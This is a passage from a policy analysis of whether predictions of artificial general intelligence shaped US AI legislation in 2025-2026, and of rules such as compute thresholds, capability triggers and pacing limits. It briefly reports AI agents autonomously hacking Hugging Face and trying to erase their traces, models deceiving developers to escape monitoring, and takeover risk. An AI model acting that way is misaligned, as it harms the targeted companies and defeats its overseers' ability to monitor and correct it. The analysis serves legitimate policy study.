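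State governments had an interest in keeping their powers. The committee counted 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the opponents. States that regulated AI also risked losing money. Insurance Journal reported that the Senate's version would have barred them only from a new $500 million fund, but Cantwell said it put $42 billion of broadband money at risk.

Lobbying by the largest companies cannot explain why the Senate voted 99-1 to remove the moratorium, because those companies wanted to keep it. The moratorium was the top priority for Microsoft, Meta and others, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

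The argument closest to Amodei's came from Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican in the House. She wrote on X on 3 June, two days before Amodei's article appeared, that nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years and that tying the states' hands could be dangerous. She therefore did not get the argument from his article. Her point was also that the future is uncertain, which someone can believe without expecting AGI by any particular date.

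The senators agreed less than the lopsided vote suggests. Brown and O'Brien quoted the head of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, as saying that only hours earlier the moratorium had looked as if it might survive. After the compromise collapsed, even Cruz voted to remove the moratorium. Some of the 99 senators who voted to remove it probably did so only because it was going to fail anyway, so their votes aren't evidence of when they expected AGI. The evidence that Amodei's prediction affected the vote is weak.

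### State laws in California and New York

California and New York passed the first American laws aimed at frontier models. Supporters often argued that AI was advancing quickly, so if predictions affected any American legislation before 2026, they probably affected these laws.

| Bill | Outcome | Governor's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 | It covered models because of their size and cost, without enough evidence about the risks of their use |
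| California's SB 53 | Newsom signed it in September 2025 | It protects the public and lets the industry keep growing |
| New York's RAISE Act | Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, with changes | It creates a common standard with California while the federal government fails to act |

SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans and be able to shut their models down. In its findings, the legislature said that future AI might help people create biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. It gave no date for this and did not mention AGI.

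In his veto message, Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do. Earlier that month, at a technology conference in San Francisco, he had distinguished AI's demonstrable risks from its hypothetical ones. He also had an economic reason for caution, since, as he noted in the message, California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

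The company leaders who expected powerful AI soon disagreed about the bill. OpenAI opposed it, Musk supported it, and Anthropic said after it was amended that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Believing their predictions about when powerful AI would arrive would therefore not have been enough for Newsom to decide whether to sign it.

SB 53 began in January 2025 as a narrower bill about whistleblowers and public computing. After the veto, Newsom had asked a group of experts how to regulate frontier models, and in June 2025 they recommended more transparency. In July, the bill's author, Scott Wiener, added the duties to publish safety practices. By then, the Senate had removed the moratorium that might have blocked them.

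Anthropic used a timeline argument when it endorsed SB 53 that September, saying that "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington". The legislature's findings described the frontier of AI as rapidly evolving and mentioned hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The experts had warned that the opportunity to set good rules might not last. A general belief that AI is improving quickly therefore played a part in SB 53, but neither the findings nor Newsom's signing statement gave a date for AGI. The evidence that a predicted date affected the law is weak, because the experts' report and the bill's milder terms explain why Newsom signed it after vetoing the earlier one.

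Hochul's reasons for signing the RAISE Act had even less to do with any prediction. She wanted New York's law to match California's, and she criticised Washington for failing to protect the public. She signed about a week after Trump's executive order against state AI laws, so she may have acted partly to defy him. She had insisted on changes that cut the highest fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Industry pressure explains that reduction much better than a fear that AGI was close.

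### The federal actions of June 2026

By the summer of 2026, officials could react to demonstrated AI capabilities as well as predictions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown unusual hacking ability that spring, and in June the Trump administration took its first strong actions on frontier models.

An executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department went further and used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes all three steps.

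The order followed Amodei's warning in January that powerful AI might be one to two years away. But early access lets officials test what a finished model can do, such as whether it can break into computer networks. In 30 days of testing, they will learn very little about when AGI will arrive, so the order would have made as much sense to someone who expected AGI in 2050.

The withdrawal of Anthropic's models is harder to explain. The most likely reason is the models' abilities, but the administration may have wanted to punish Anthropic, with which it was already in conflict over military use of AI. The European AI Forum, an association worried about Europe losing access to American models, complained that US authorities could cut off millions of people "without public justification". The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its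 testing framework, so outsiders still cannot check its reasons.

There is therefore moderate evidence that AI's existing abilities caused these actions, and weak evidence that predicted dates for AGI did. Company leaders affected the order more directly, delaying it by phoning Trump in May.

### Congress in the autumn of 2026

In September 2026, Amodei, Altman, Hassabis and Musk all supported slowing AI down, and Congress was debating new rules within days. It would be easy to conclude that their warnings started the debate, but much of it was already under way:

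| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| Summer | Eleven AI bills pass the committee stage in the House |
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
| Week of 7 September | Senator Josh Hawley opens an investigation into OpenAI |
| 10 September | People who know about negotiations over AI rules speak to Semafor |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes his essay, and the other leaders endorse it |
| 15 September | Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal press for a vote on their AI bill |
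| 29 September | Semafor reports that bipartisan talks in the Senate have stalled |
| 7 October | Cantwell publishes a framework for regulating AI |
| Early December | Three bills on frontier models are before Congress, one of them still a discussion draft |

Hawley's investigation of OpenAI is the clearest case of cause and effect. ABC News reported that he opened it because OpenAI's system had hacked another company on its own. He named the incident, the investigation followed it, and no other cause explains so well why he chose OpenAI. Together these facts are strong evidence that the incident influenced him, and evidence of this kind is mostly missing for the predictions.

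*Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) also linked the new proposals to cyber incidents and to growing concern that developers were losing control of their models. The essays may have added to the pressure. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported Hawley and Blumenthal's demand for a vote three days after Amodei's essay. But Hawley was already investigating OpenAI, so it is impossible to tell how much the essay influenced him.

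The leaders' agreement did not lead to agreement in Congress. In *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, Gold and Wu (2026) found that even the companies disagreed about the Senate's talks. OpenAI was the most supportive, while Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups feared that the result would let the industry police itself. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, played down his own role and spoke of a "partnership" with the companies.

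The Senate negotiators' draft would have imposed a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. It would also have overridden state AI laws. Two weeks later the talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a joint bill before the November election.

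Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* on 17 September that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor, including one that would have required transparency, incident reports and outside audits. Senator Rick Scott listed other things Congress had failed to do and asked reporters, "So you think we're going to get AI done?"

Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reported that Cantwell's framework included a federal role in testing AI. The 2026 debate gave her a chance to promote an idea she already supported, as she had sponsored a bill in 2024 to give the government's AI safety institute a basis in law. When she fought the moratorium in 2025, she talked about robocalls and deepfakes.

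Elections were another cause, because they gave politicians a reason to support regulation whatever they thought about AGI. Democrats pushed harder for rules as the midterms approached, and former president Barack Obama urged possible presidential candidates to develop a clear plan for AI, according to ABC News. A poll for the newsletter Transformer found that voters wanted the next president to back a slowdown.

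By 4 December 2026, Congress had not enacted a law to regulate frontier models. In 2025 it had passed the Take It Down Act, which bans publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. That law addresses a harm many people had already suffered, and it passed almost unanimously.

The newest proposals on frontier models were much stronger than the earlier ones. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, described three:

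| Bill | How it would work | Support |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model | Introduced by Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations check models, with no binding federal safety standards | Led by Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators work inside AI companies and test models before internal or outside use | Two Democrats and one Republican |

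All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, a large change from the September Senate draft.

The SAFE AI Act provides the best evidence that a company leader's argument influenced a bill. It would let the regulator require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to maintain human oversight of AI research. In September, Amodei had asked for embedded evaluators and a slower pace. The draft's sponsors could not have relied much on his longer plan of 30 November, because they released the draft the same week.

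The similar wording is evidence that his policy ideas had spread, but not that the drafters accepted his dates. The draft would let the commerce secretary halt dangerous models almost immediately after it became law, but most of its other measures would start 18 months later. If the president signed it at the end of June 2027, those measures would begin at the end of December 2028, a month after the median date Kokotajlo gave in August for AI that matches top experts. The emergency power fits a fear that AGI is close, but the long delay doesn't, unless the drafters thought that nobody could set up a regulator any faster. The evidence that leaders' predictions influenced the draft is moderate at best, and the draft was a long way from becoming law.

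The leaders got no further with the White House than September's voluntary accord.

### Surveys and experiments

Any individual decision has several possible causes. An experiment can isolate the effect of predictions by giving randomly chosen groups of people different predicted dates for artificial general intelligence and comparing which policies they then support.

Anil Menon of UC Merced and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University ran a survey experiment with 2,440 American adults in March 2024, according to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). They divided participants at random into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to replace workers in a wide range of jobs, each with a different date: 2026, 2030 or 2060. The fourth group read no prediction. Participants then gave their views on job losses and on policies such as limits on automation,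 money for retraining and a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone).

The predicted date made no clear difference to which policies people supported, and earlier dates did not generally make people more worried. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a prediction, those participants were somewhat more concerned about unemployment than the fourth group, which had not read one, but they were no more supportive of the policies.

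UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reported that only the people who read the 2060 date were significantly more worried about losing jobs than those who read no prediction. Menon and Zhang suggested that 2060 may have seemed more credible than an imminent date. If so, a chief executive who predicts AGI within two years may persuade fewer people than one who predicts it in twenty. But the finding could easily be chance, because it was one significant result among several comparisons. It also does not show that the 2060 group was significantly more worried than the 2026 group.

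The experiment could also have missed a small effect. If the groups were equal in size, each had 610 people. For a policy that about half of participants support, the margin of error on the difference between two such groups is about six percentage points. If giving an early date raised support by three points, the experiment would probably not have detected it.

There are better reasons to be cautious about applying the result to lawmakers. The participants were members of the public, who read one short text and had no decision to make. The policies dealt with unemployment, and people may respond differently to a date that comes with a warning about hacking or extinction. The participants also answered two years before AI agents broke into a company's servers, when a date of 2026 may have seemed absurd.

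Research on legislators has not tested whether predictions of AGI change their decisions. In an experiment with state legislators, Schiff and Schiff (2024) found that stories about AI's social, ethical and economic effects were as persuasive as expert information. If that applies to AGI too, a memorable phrase such as "a country of geniuses" might affect a legislator as much as the data behind a forecast. But the experiment did not compare early and late predicted dates for AGI.

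Surveys are less informative because they do not show what caused the answers:

- Schiff and a colleague used answers from 129 state legislators in 44 states to study whether AI policy was becoming more partisan. There are about 7,400 state legislators, so fewer than 2% took part.
- Forty of Ohio's 132 legislators answered an anonymous poll in March 2026. Most used AI in their work, but there was no clear view of how to regulate it or who should do so, according to Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026).
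- Among congressional aides who answered another survey, 57% wanted a mixture of federal and state rules, with almost no difference between the parties, according to HillFaith's *Most Congressional Aides Want Fed/State Mix of AI Regs*.
- *Local US Officials' Views on the Impacts and Governance of AI* surveyed local policymakers in 2022 and again in 2023, after ChatGPT had appeared. They expressed a mixture of concern, optimism and uncertainty.

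The aides' answers suggest that Trump's case for overriding state laws had not persuaded most of the staff who responded, even in his own party. None of these surveys tested whether a predicted date changes a policymaker's mind, and no good study of that question seems to exist.

Researchers could test whether predictions affect lawmakers' support for bills by sending state legislators the same briefing with different AGI dates and asking which of several real bills they would support. If a tenth of the 7,400 state legislators took part and were split between two dates, each group would have about 370 people. The margin of error for the difference between the groups would be around seven percentage points, so researchers could detect a large effect but not one of two or three points, which might still decide a close vote.

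## Rules that do not depend on knowing the date

Lawmakers who cannot agree on when AGI will arrive can still base a law on what developers and their models do. Some duties can apply from the first day, just as building codes require smoke alarms although nobody knows when a building will catch fire. Others can begin when a developer uses a certain amount of computing power or when a model shows a dangerous ability. Lawmakers can also set a date to review the law or let it expire.

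### Duties that apply at once

California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If someone's life is in imminent danger, they must tell the authorities within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. The law prohibits retaliation against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger.

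The value of these duties depends on their definitions. Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic if a frontier model could foreseeably contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, according to the text on the legal database Counsel Stack. Most of the incidents that developers must report involve death, injury or harm on that scale. The Hugging Face attack did so little damage that OpenAI would probably have had to report it only under a clause about models that deceive their developers to escape monitoring. The agents tried to erase their traces, but lawyers could argue about whether that was enough for the clause to apply. A duty to report near misses would give officials more warning.

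Amodei's November plan would require a risk assessment whenever a developer starts training a frontier model or using one internally, as Parekh explained. The assessment would come early enough to change what the developer does next.

If AGI comes soon, incident-reporting duties will let officials see what is happening but will not stop it. If it comes late, officials will have years of reports showing whether incidents are becoming more serious. If it never comes, they will still have learned about ordinary accidents and hacking, in return for some paperwork.

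### Compute thresholds

Most laws on frontier models use a compute threshold to decide which developers they cover. For a common type of language model, the number of calculations in the first stage of training is roughly:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or parts of words it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. Developers can calculate this number before training begins, so a threshold based on it can impose duties before a dangerous model exists, whereas a model's abilities can be tested only once there is a model.

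The EU's threshold is a tenth of California's, and the two laws also count different things:

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| What counts | Training and other work to improve the model before release, including generating artificial training data | The original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes |
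| Company size | Any | Strictest duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Models below the threshold | The Commission can add them | Not covered |
| Who can change the number | The Commission, unless the Parliament or member states object | The legislature |

In the EU, a model above the threshold is presumed to pose "systemic risk", though its developer can argue that it does not. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, protect it from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

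In December 2026, Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. The figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, according to a clarification from Anthropic that backslashN (2026) passed on in *backslashN's Shortform*, so it is close to what California's SB 53 counts. Most of Anthropic's 2026 releases were therefore apparently not "frontier models" under that law.

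That does not exempt Anthropic from the law altogether. A company that has trained even one model with more than 10²⁶ operations counts as a frontier developer, and a commenter on backslashN's post guessed that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, were trained with more than that. The EU's threshold probably covers more of the Claude models, but Kaplan's statement does not establish how many, because a model trained with a third of 10²⁶ operations would be well above that threshold and one trained with a twentieth would be below it.

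Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had usually been too high. A regulator relying on them could wrongly conclude that a model was covered, so enforcement requires access to the company's records.

### How better algorithms erode a threshold

If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls like this:

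operations needed after t years = operations needed now ÷ 6ᵗ

A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two years, which is below even the EU's threshold. The EU's threshold is a tenth of California's, but an equally capable model could fall below it only about 15 months later.

New frontier models may still exceed both thresholds if companies use better algorithms to build stronger models instead of cheaper ones. But a smaller company could then match last year's frontier models without any of the duties that applied to them.

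Lawmakers could divide the threshold by six every year. After three years, California's would be about 4.6 × 10²³ operations, not far above the 10²³ that the Commission's guidelines use as a sign that a model is general-purpose. The law would then cover many models that nobody considers dangerous. SB 53's revenue test would spare small companies the strictest duties, even those with dangerous models.

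As computing gets cheaper, more developers of ordinary models will cross any fixed computing threshold. If AGI comes soon, today's thresholds may still cover many of the models that matter. If it comes late, an old threshold could miss a dangerous model that uses little computing, while covering a harmless one that uses more than it needs. If it never comes, the law will cover more and more ordinary software unless someone raises the threshold.

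Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Companies would agree not to pass each limit until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. A company could not escape the limit by using a better pretraining algorithm, because a better algorithm also lowers the loss.

But, as Kaplan points out, the measure ignores reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models with about the same pretraining loss. GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of capability and o3 scored 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would have applied equally to both models. It would also have given OpenAI a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has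 safety problems of its own.

### Traits that trigger a ban

A capability trigger avoids these problems by applying a rule only once a model has specified abilities. Such rules are compatible with many beliefs about how fast AI will progress, but they depend on accurate tests, as the grant-maker Open Philanthropy noted in a call for research.

Some dangerous abilities are fairly easy to test. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes an experiment in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. If the model greatly raises their success rate, it has crossed a threshold its developer set in advance.

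The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, has much broader triggers. It would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

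Sanders and Casar write in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, that it treats AI that can match people "across a broad range of domains or tasks" as superintelligence. Researchers would call much of this AGI, so the ban would start earlier than the bill's title suggests.

Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence would apply earlier still because it also covers systems with at least one of six "precursor" traits. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even inside a company. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the first trait as the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another involves getting around restrictions to hack into computers.

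Reason objects that the bill would ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. Any capability trigger does this, because its purpose is to act before harm occurs. The vagueness of the traits is a more serious problem. In November, AI Futures Project calculated that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, and a court would have to decide whether that counted as "greatly". The word "automate" has no minimum. A simple program that tries different training settings overnight automates part of AI research, and engineers have used such programs for years. Security companies also sell tools that break into a client's network, with permission, to find its weaknesses.

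When the sponsors announced the bill, they said that existing models could already hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI". By their own account, existing models already meet the bill's triggers, so it would immediately ban today's frontier models. That might be good policy if catastrophe is near, but if AGI is decades away or never comes, the country would give up useful systems for little benefit. A clear definition is more important because the penalties apply to reckless as well as deliberate violations and include up to 20 years in prison in some cases.

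Casar has since said that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement should be a priority for the next Congress. That bill would need to define the term. Reason found that the larger bill uses it only once and never defines it.

### A speed limit on self-improvement

Amodei proposes a delay instead of a ban. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a model to help build its successor, though they could still use it for safety and security work during that time. The delay would apply only to significantly more capable models from companies near the frontier.

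The wait would disrupt research more as the danger grew. If models do 5% of a company's research, staff can carry on almost normally during the wait. If models do 90%, most of the research has to stop or go back to using an older model. People who think AI will never do much AI research should therefore expect the rule to cause little disruption, while those who think it soon will should expect a large effect.

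But a company could avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps. If a law required a wait only after a gain of at least 10% on some measure, ten successive gains of 5% would compound to 63% without triggering one. Lawmakers could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that went through a wait, instead of with its predecessor. They would also have to decide when the wait begins, because companies often keep training a model after they start using it.

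Basing a rule on the purpose of research is another weakness. In the passage Häggström quotes, Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait covers research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". A researcher might use a new model to find errors in training data in order to make the next model less deceptive. That work could also make the next model more capable, yet the company could honestly describe it as safety research.

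In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) consider what should count as capabilities work under limits on computing. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does, but that would leave no room for extra safety research. They therefore exclude some safety and product work but prefer to count too much rather than too little. They also mostly ignore work that needs little computing, which keeps the rule manageable but could miss a small experiment that leads to a much better algorithm.

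Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping the share of a company's computing that goes to capabilities research, a rule that would not require testing models. In their example, a company cuts that share from 64% to 19%, and an independent auditor checks its figures. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration in AI progress by about a year, which they think is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover.

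A percentage cap also allows more research computing as companies grow. Cutting research from 64% to 15% of a company's computing reduces research computing by a factor of about 4.3. If the company's total computing grew by a factor of 2.5 each year, its research computing would return to the original amount in about 19 months, though it would still be far below what it would have been without the cap.

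### Who measures, and whether a trigger fires in time

A company can measure its own models more easily than outsiders can, but it has an interest in the results. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators from several organisations monitor such figures. A House bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would instead have the federal standards agency NIST track AI self-improvement, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. A government agency would be more independent of the companies, but it would need access to their internal records to learn as much.

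Even an independent evaluator may be unable to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. For example, METR's estimate of Anthropic's rate of progress was too uncertain to show whether it would have met a trigger set at twice the historical rate. Kinniment and colleagues also warn that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. A statute that named a particular test could soon be out of date, so lawmakers would do better to define the ability and let an agency choose the tests. That gives officials more discretion, which they could use to favour or punish a company. Amodei's June proposal asked for safeguards against this.

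Triggers are also difficult to use because AI can advance quickly between checks. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI completed 26% of its internal AI research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. At that pace of five percentage points a month, the share would rise from 1% to 61% in a year, and a regulator who checked annually could miss everything in between. Monthly figures would help only if the law already specified what happens when the trigger is met. Otherwise, officials would have to write the rules then, causing the delay that the trigger was supposed to avoid.

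A good capability trigger could work whether AGI comes soon, late or never, because it restricts developers only once a model has a specified ability. Until then, the main burden is testing. If the ability appears before there is a reliable test for it, the trigger gives no protection.

### Review and expiry clauses

From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to update SB 53's definitions, including that of a frontier model. Kaplan's disclosure gives it an obvious subject for its first report. The department can only recommend a change, whereas the European Commission can change its own threshold without a new law.

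An expiry clause ends a rule unless lawmakers renew it. A bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would create an Energy Department programme to test advanced AI, and the programme would end after seven years unless renewed, according to the bill-tracking site LegisTrack. One of its tasks would be to help Congress determine whether AI could reach superintelligence or escape human oversight, according to the bill's text on Congress.wiki. Congress could therefore use the programme's findings when deciding whether to renew it.

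A seven-year term still ties the programme to a date. If the programme began in mid-2027, it would expire in mid-2034, about a year after the Metaculus median for AGI but 16 years before the median of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts. If the experts are right and each renewal also lasts seven years, Congress would have to renew the programme three times before AGI arrives, possibly after years in which little seemed to go wrong.

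If lawmakers cannot agree on whether to keep a rule, it ends if it has an expiry clause but stays in force if it only has a review clause. Expiry suits costly restrictions that may prove unnecessary, such as a pause on development. Review is better for incident reporting, which costs little and is useful even if AGI never comes. If AGI comes soon, it could arrive before the first review or expiry date, in which case neither clause would matter.

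### One model under different rules

Suppose a company called Larkspur earns $2 billion a year and has never used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. It uses 4 × 10²⁵ operations to pretrain a new model, Heron, and 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning. An older model also writes training text for Heron, which takes another 5 × 10²⁵ operations.

Heron completes 60% of a fixed list of AI research tasks without step-by-step help. Larkspur's previous best model completed 20%. Both the company and its model are invented, but the rules are those of the laws and proposals above:

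| Rule | Does it cover Heron? | What Larkspur would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, if Larkspur offers Heron in the EU | Notify the Commission, test Heron, reduce serious risks, secure it and report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | No | Nothing |
| Amodei's testing proposal, June 2026 | Depends on the compute threshold, which his essay leaves open | If covered, submit to outside tests, after which the government could block release |
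| Amodei's speed limit, November 2026 | Yes, if the gain makes Heron "significantly more capable" | Wait 60 to 90 days before using Heron to improve the next model |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Very probably, because Heron can automate AI research | Give up Heron, since even possessing it would be illegal |

California's count is 6 × 10²⁵, because SB 53 does not mention the computing used to write artificial training text, while the EU's count is 1.1 × 10²⁶. If California used the EU's method, Heron would exceed California's threshold too, and Larkspur would be a large frontier developer with duties to publish and report. Under California's current count, an employee who warned officials about Heron might not have SB 53's protection, because the law defines catastrophic risk in terms of frontier models.

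The EU's rules have a different gap. Larkspur could keep Heron off the market and use it only to build a successor. It could then argue that the AI Act's exemption for research before release applied, although a speed limit is meant to delay this kind of use.

Under the Sanders-Casar bill, Larkspur would discover that Heron was illegal when it tested the finished model. Managers who feared prison might prefer not to run the test. A court could treat deliberate ignorance as reckless, but the law would be clearer if it required tests during training and protected developers who stop and report what they find. Amodei's speed limit gives companies less reason to avoid testing, because the penalty for reporting a result honestly is a wait of two or three months.

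### Whether the dispute about dates comes back

Critics of capability triggers can object that lawmakers have to choose how strict each one is, and that people with different timelines will choose differently. Time horizons illustrate the problem. Suppose everyone agrees that AI becomes dangerous when it can complete tasks that take a person a working year, or 2,000 hours, and that the government needs 12 months to respond. The trigger should then fire at:

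trigger horizon = dangerous horizon ÷ 2^(response time ÷ doubling time)

The trigger should be about 200 hours (five working weeks) if horizons double every 3.6 months, but it can be about 600 hours (15 weeks) if they double every 210 days, or about seven months. People who expect faster progress therefore want a trigger one-third as high, even though they agree with those who expect slower progress about the danger and the time needed to respond.

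The objection is right, but it leaves a narrower dispute. Lawmakers have to estimate how fast one measurable ability is growing, not when AI will match people at every kind of intellectual work. Forecasters disagree much less about the first question, and new measurements can partly settle it within a year. A wrong estimate also does less harm than it would in a law that imposed strict rules from a fixed year, because the rules take effect only when a model reaches the trigger.

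Lawmakers can reduce the disagreement further by attaching different consequences to different levels. Outside testing could begin at five weeks, and the power to stop training at 15. If progress were slow, the early trigger would have required only some tests. If progress were fast, the government would have about six months to respond after the second trigger instead of the 12 it needed, so it would have to use the test results to prepare before the second trigger.
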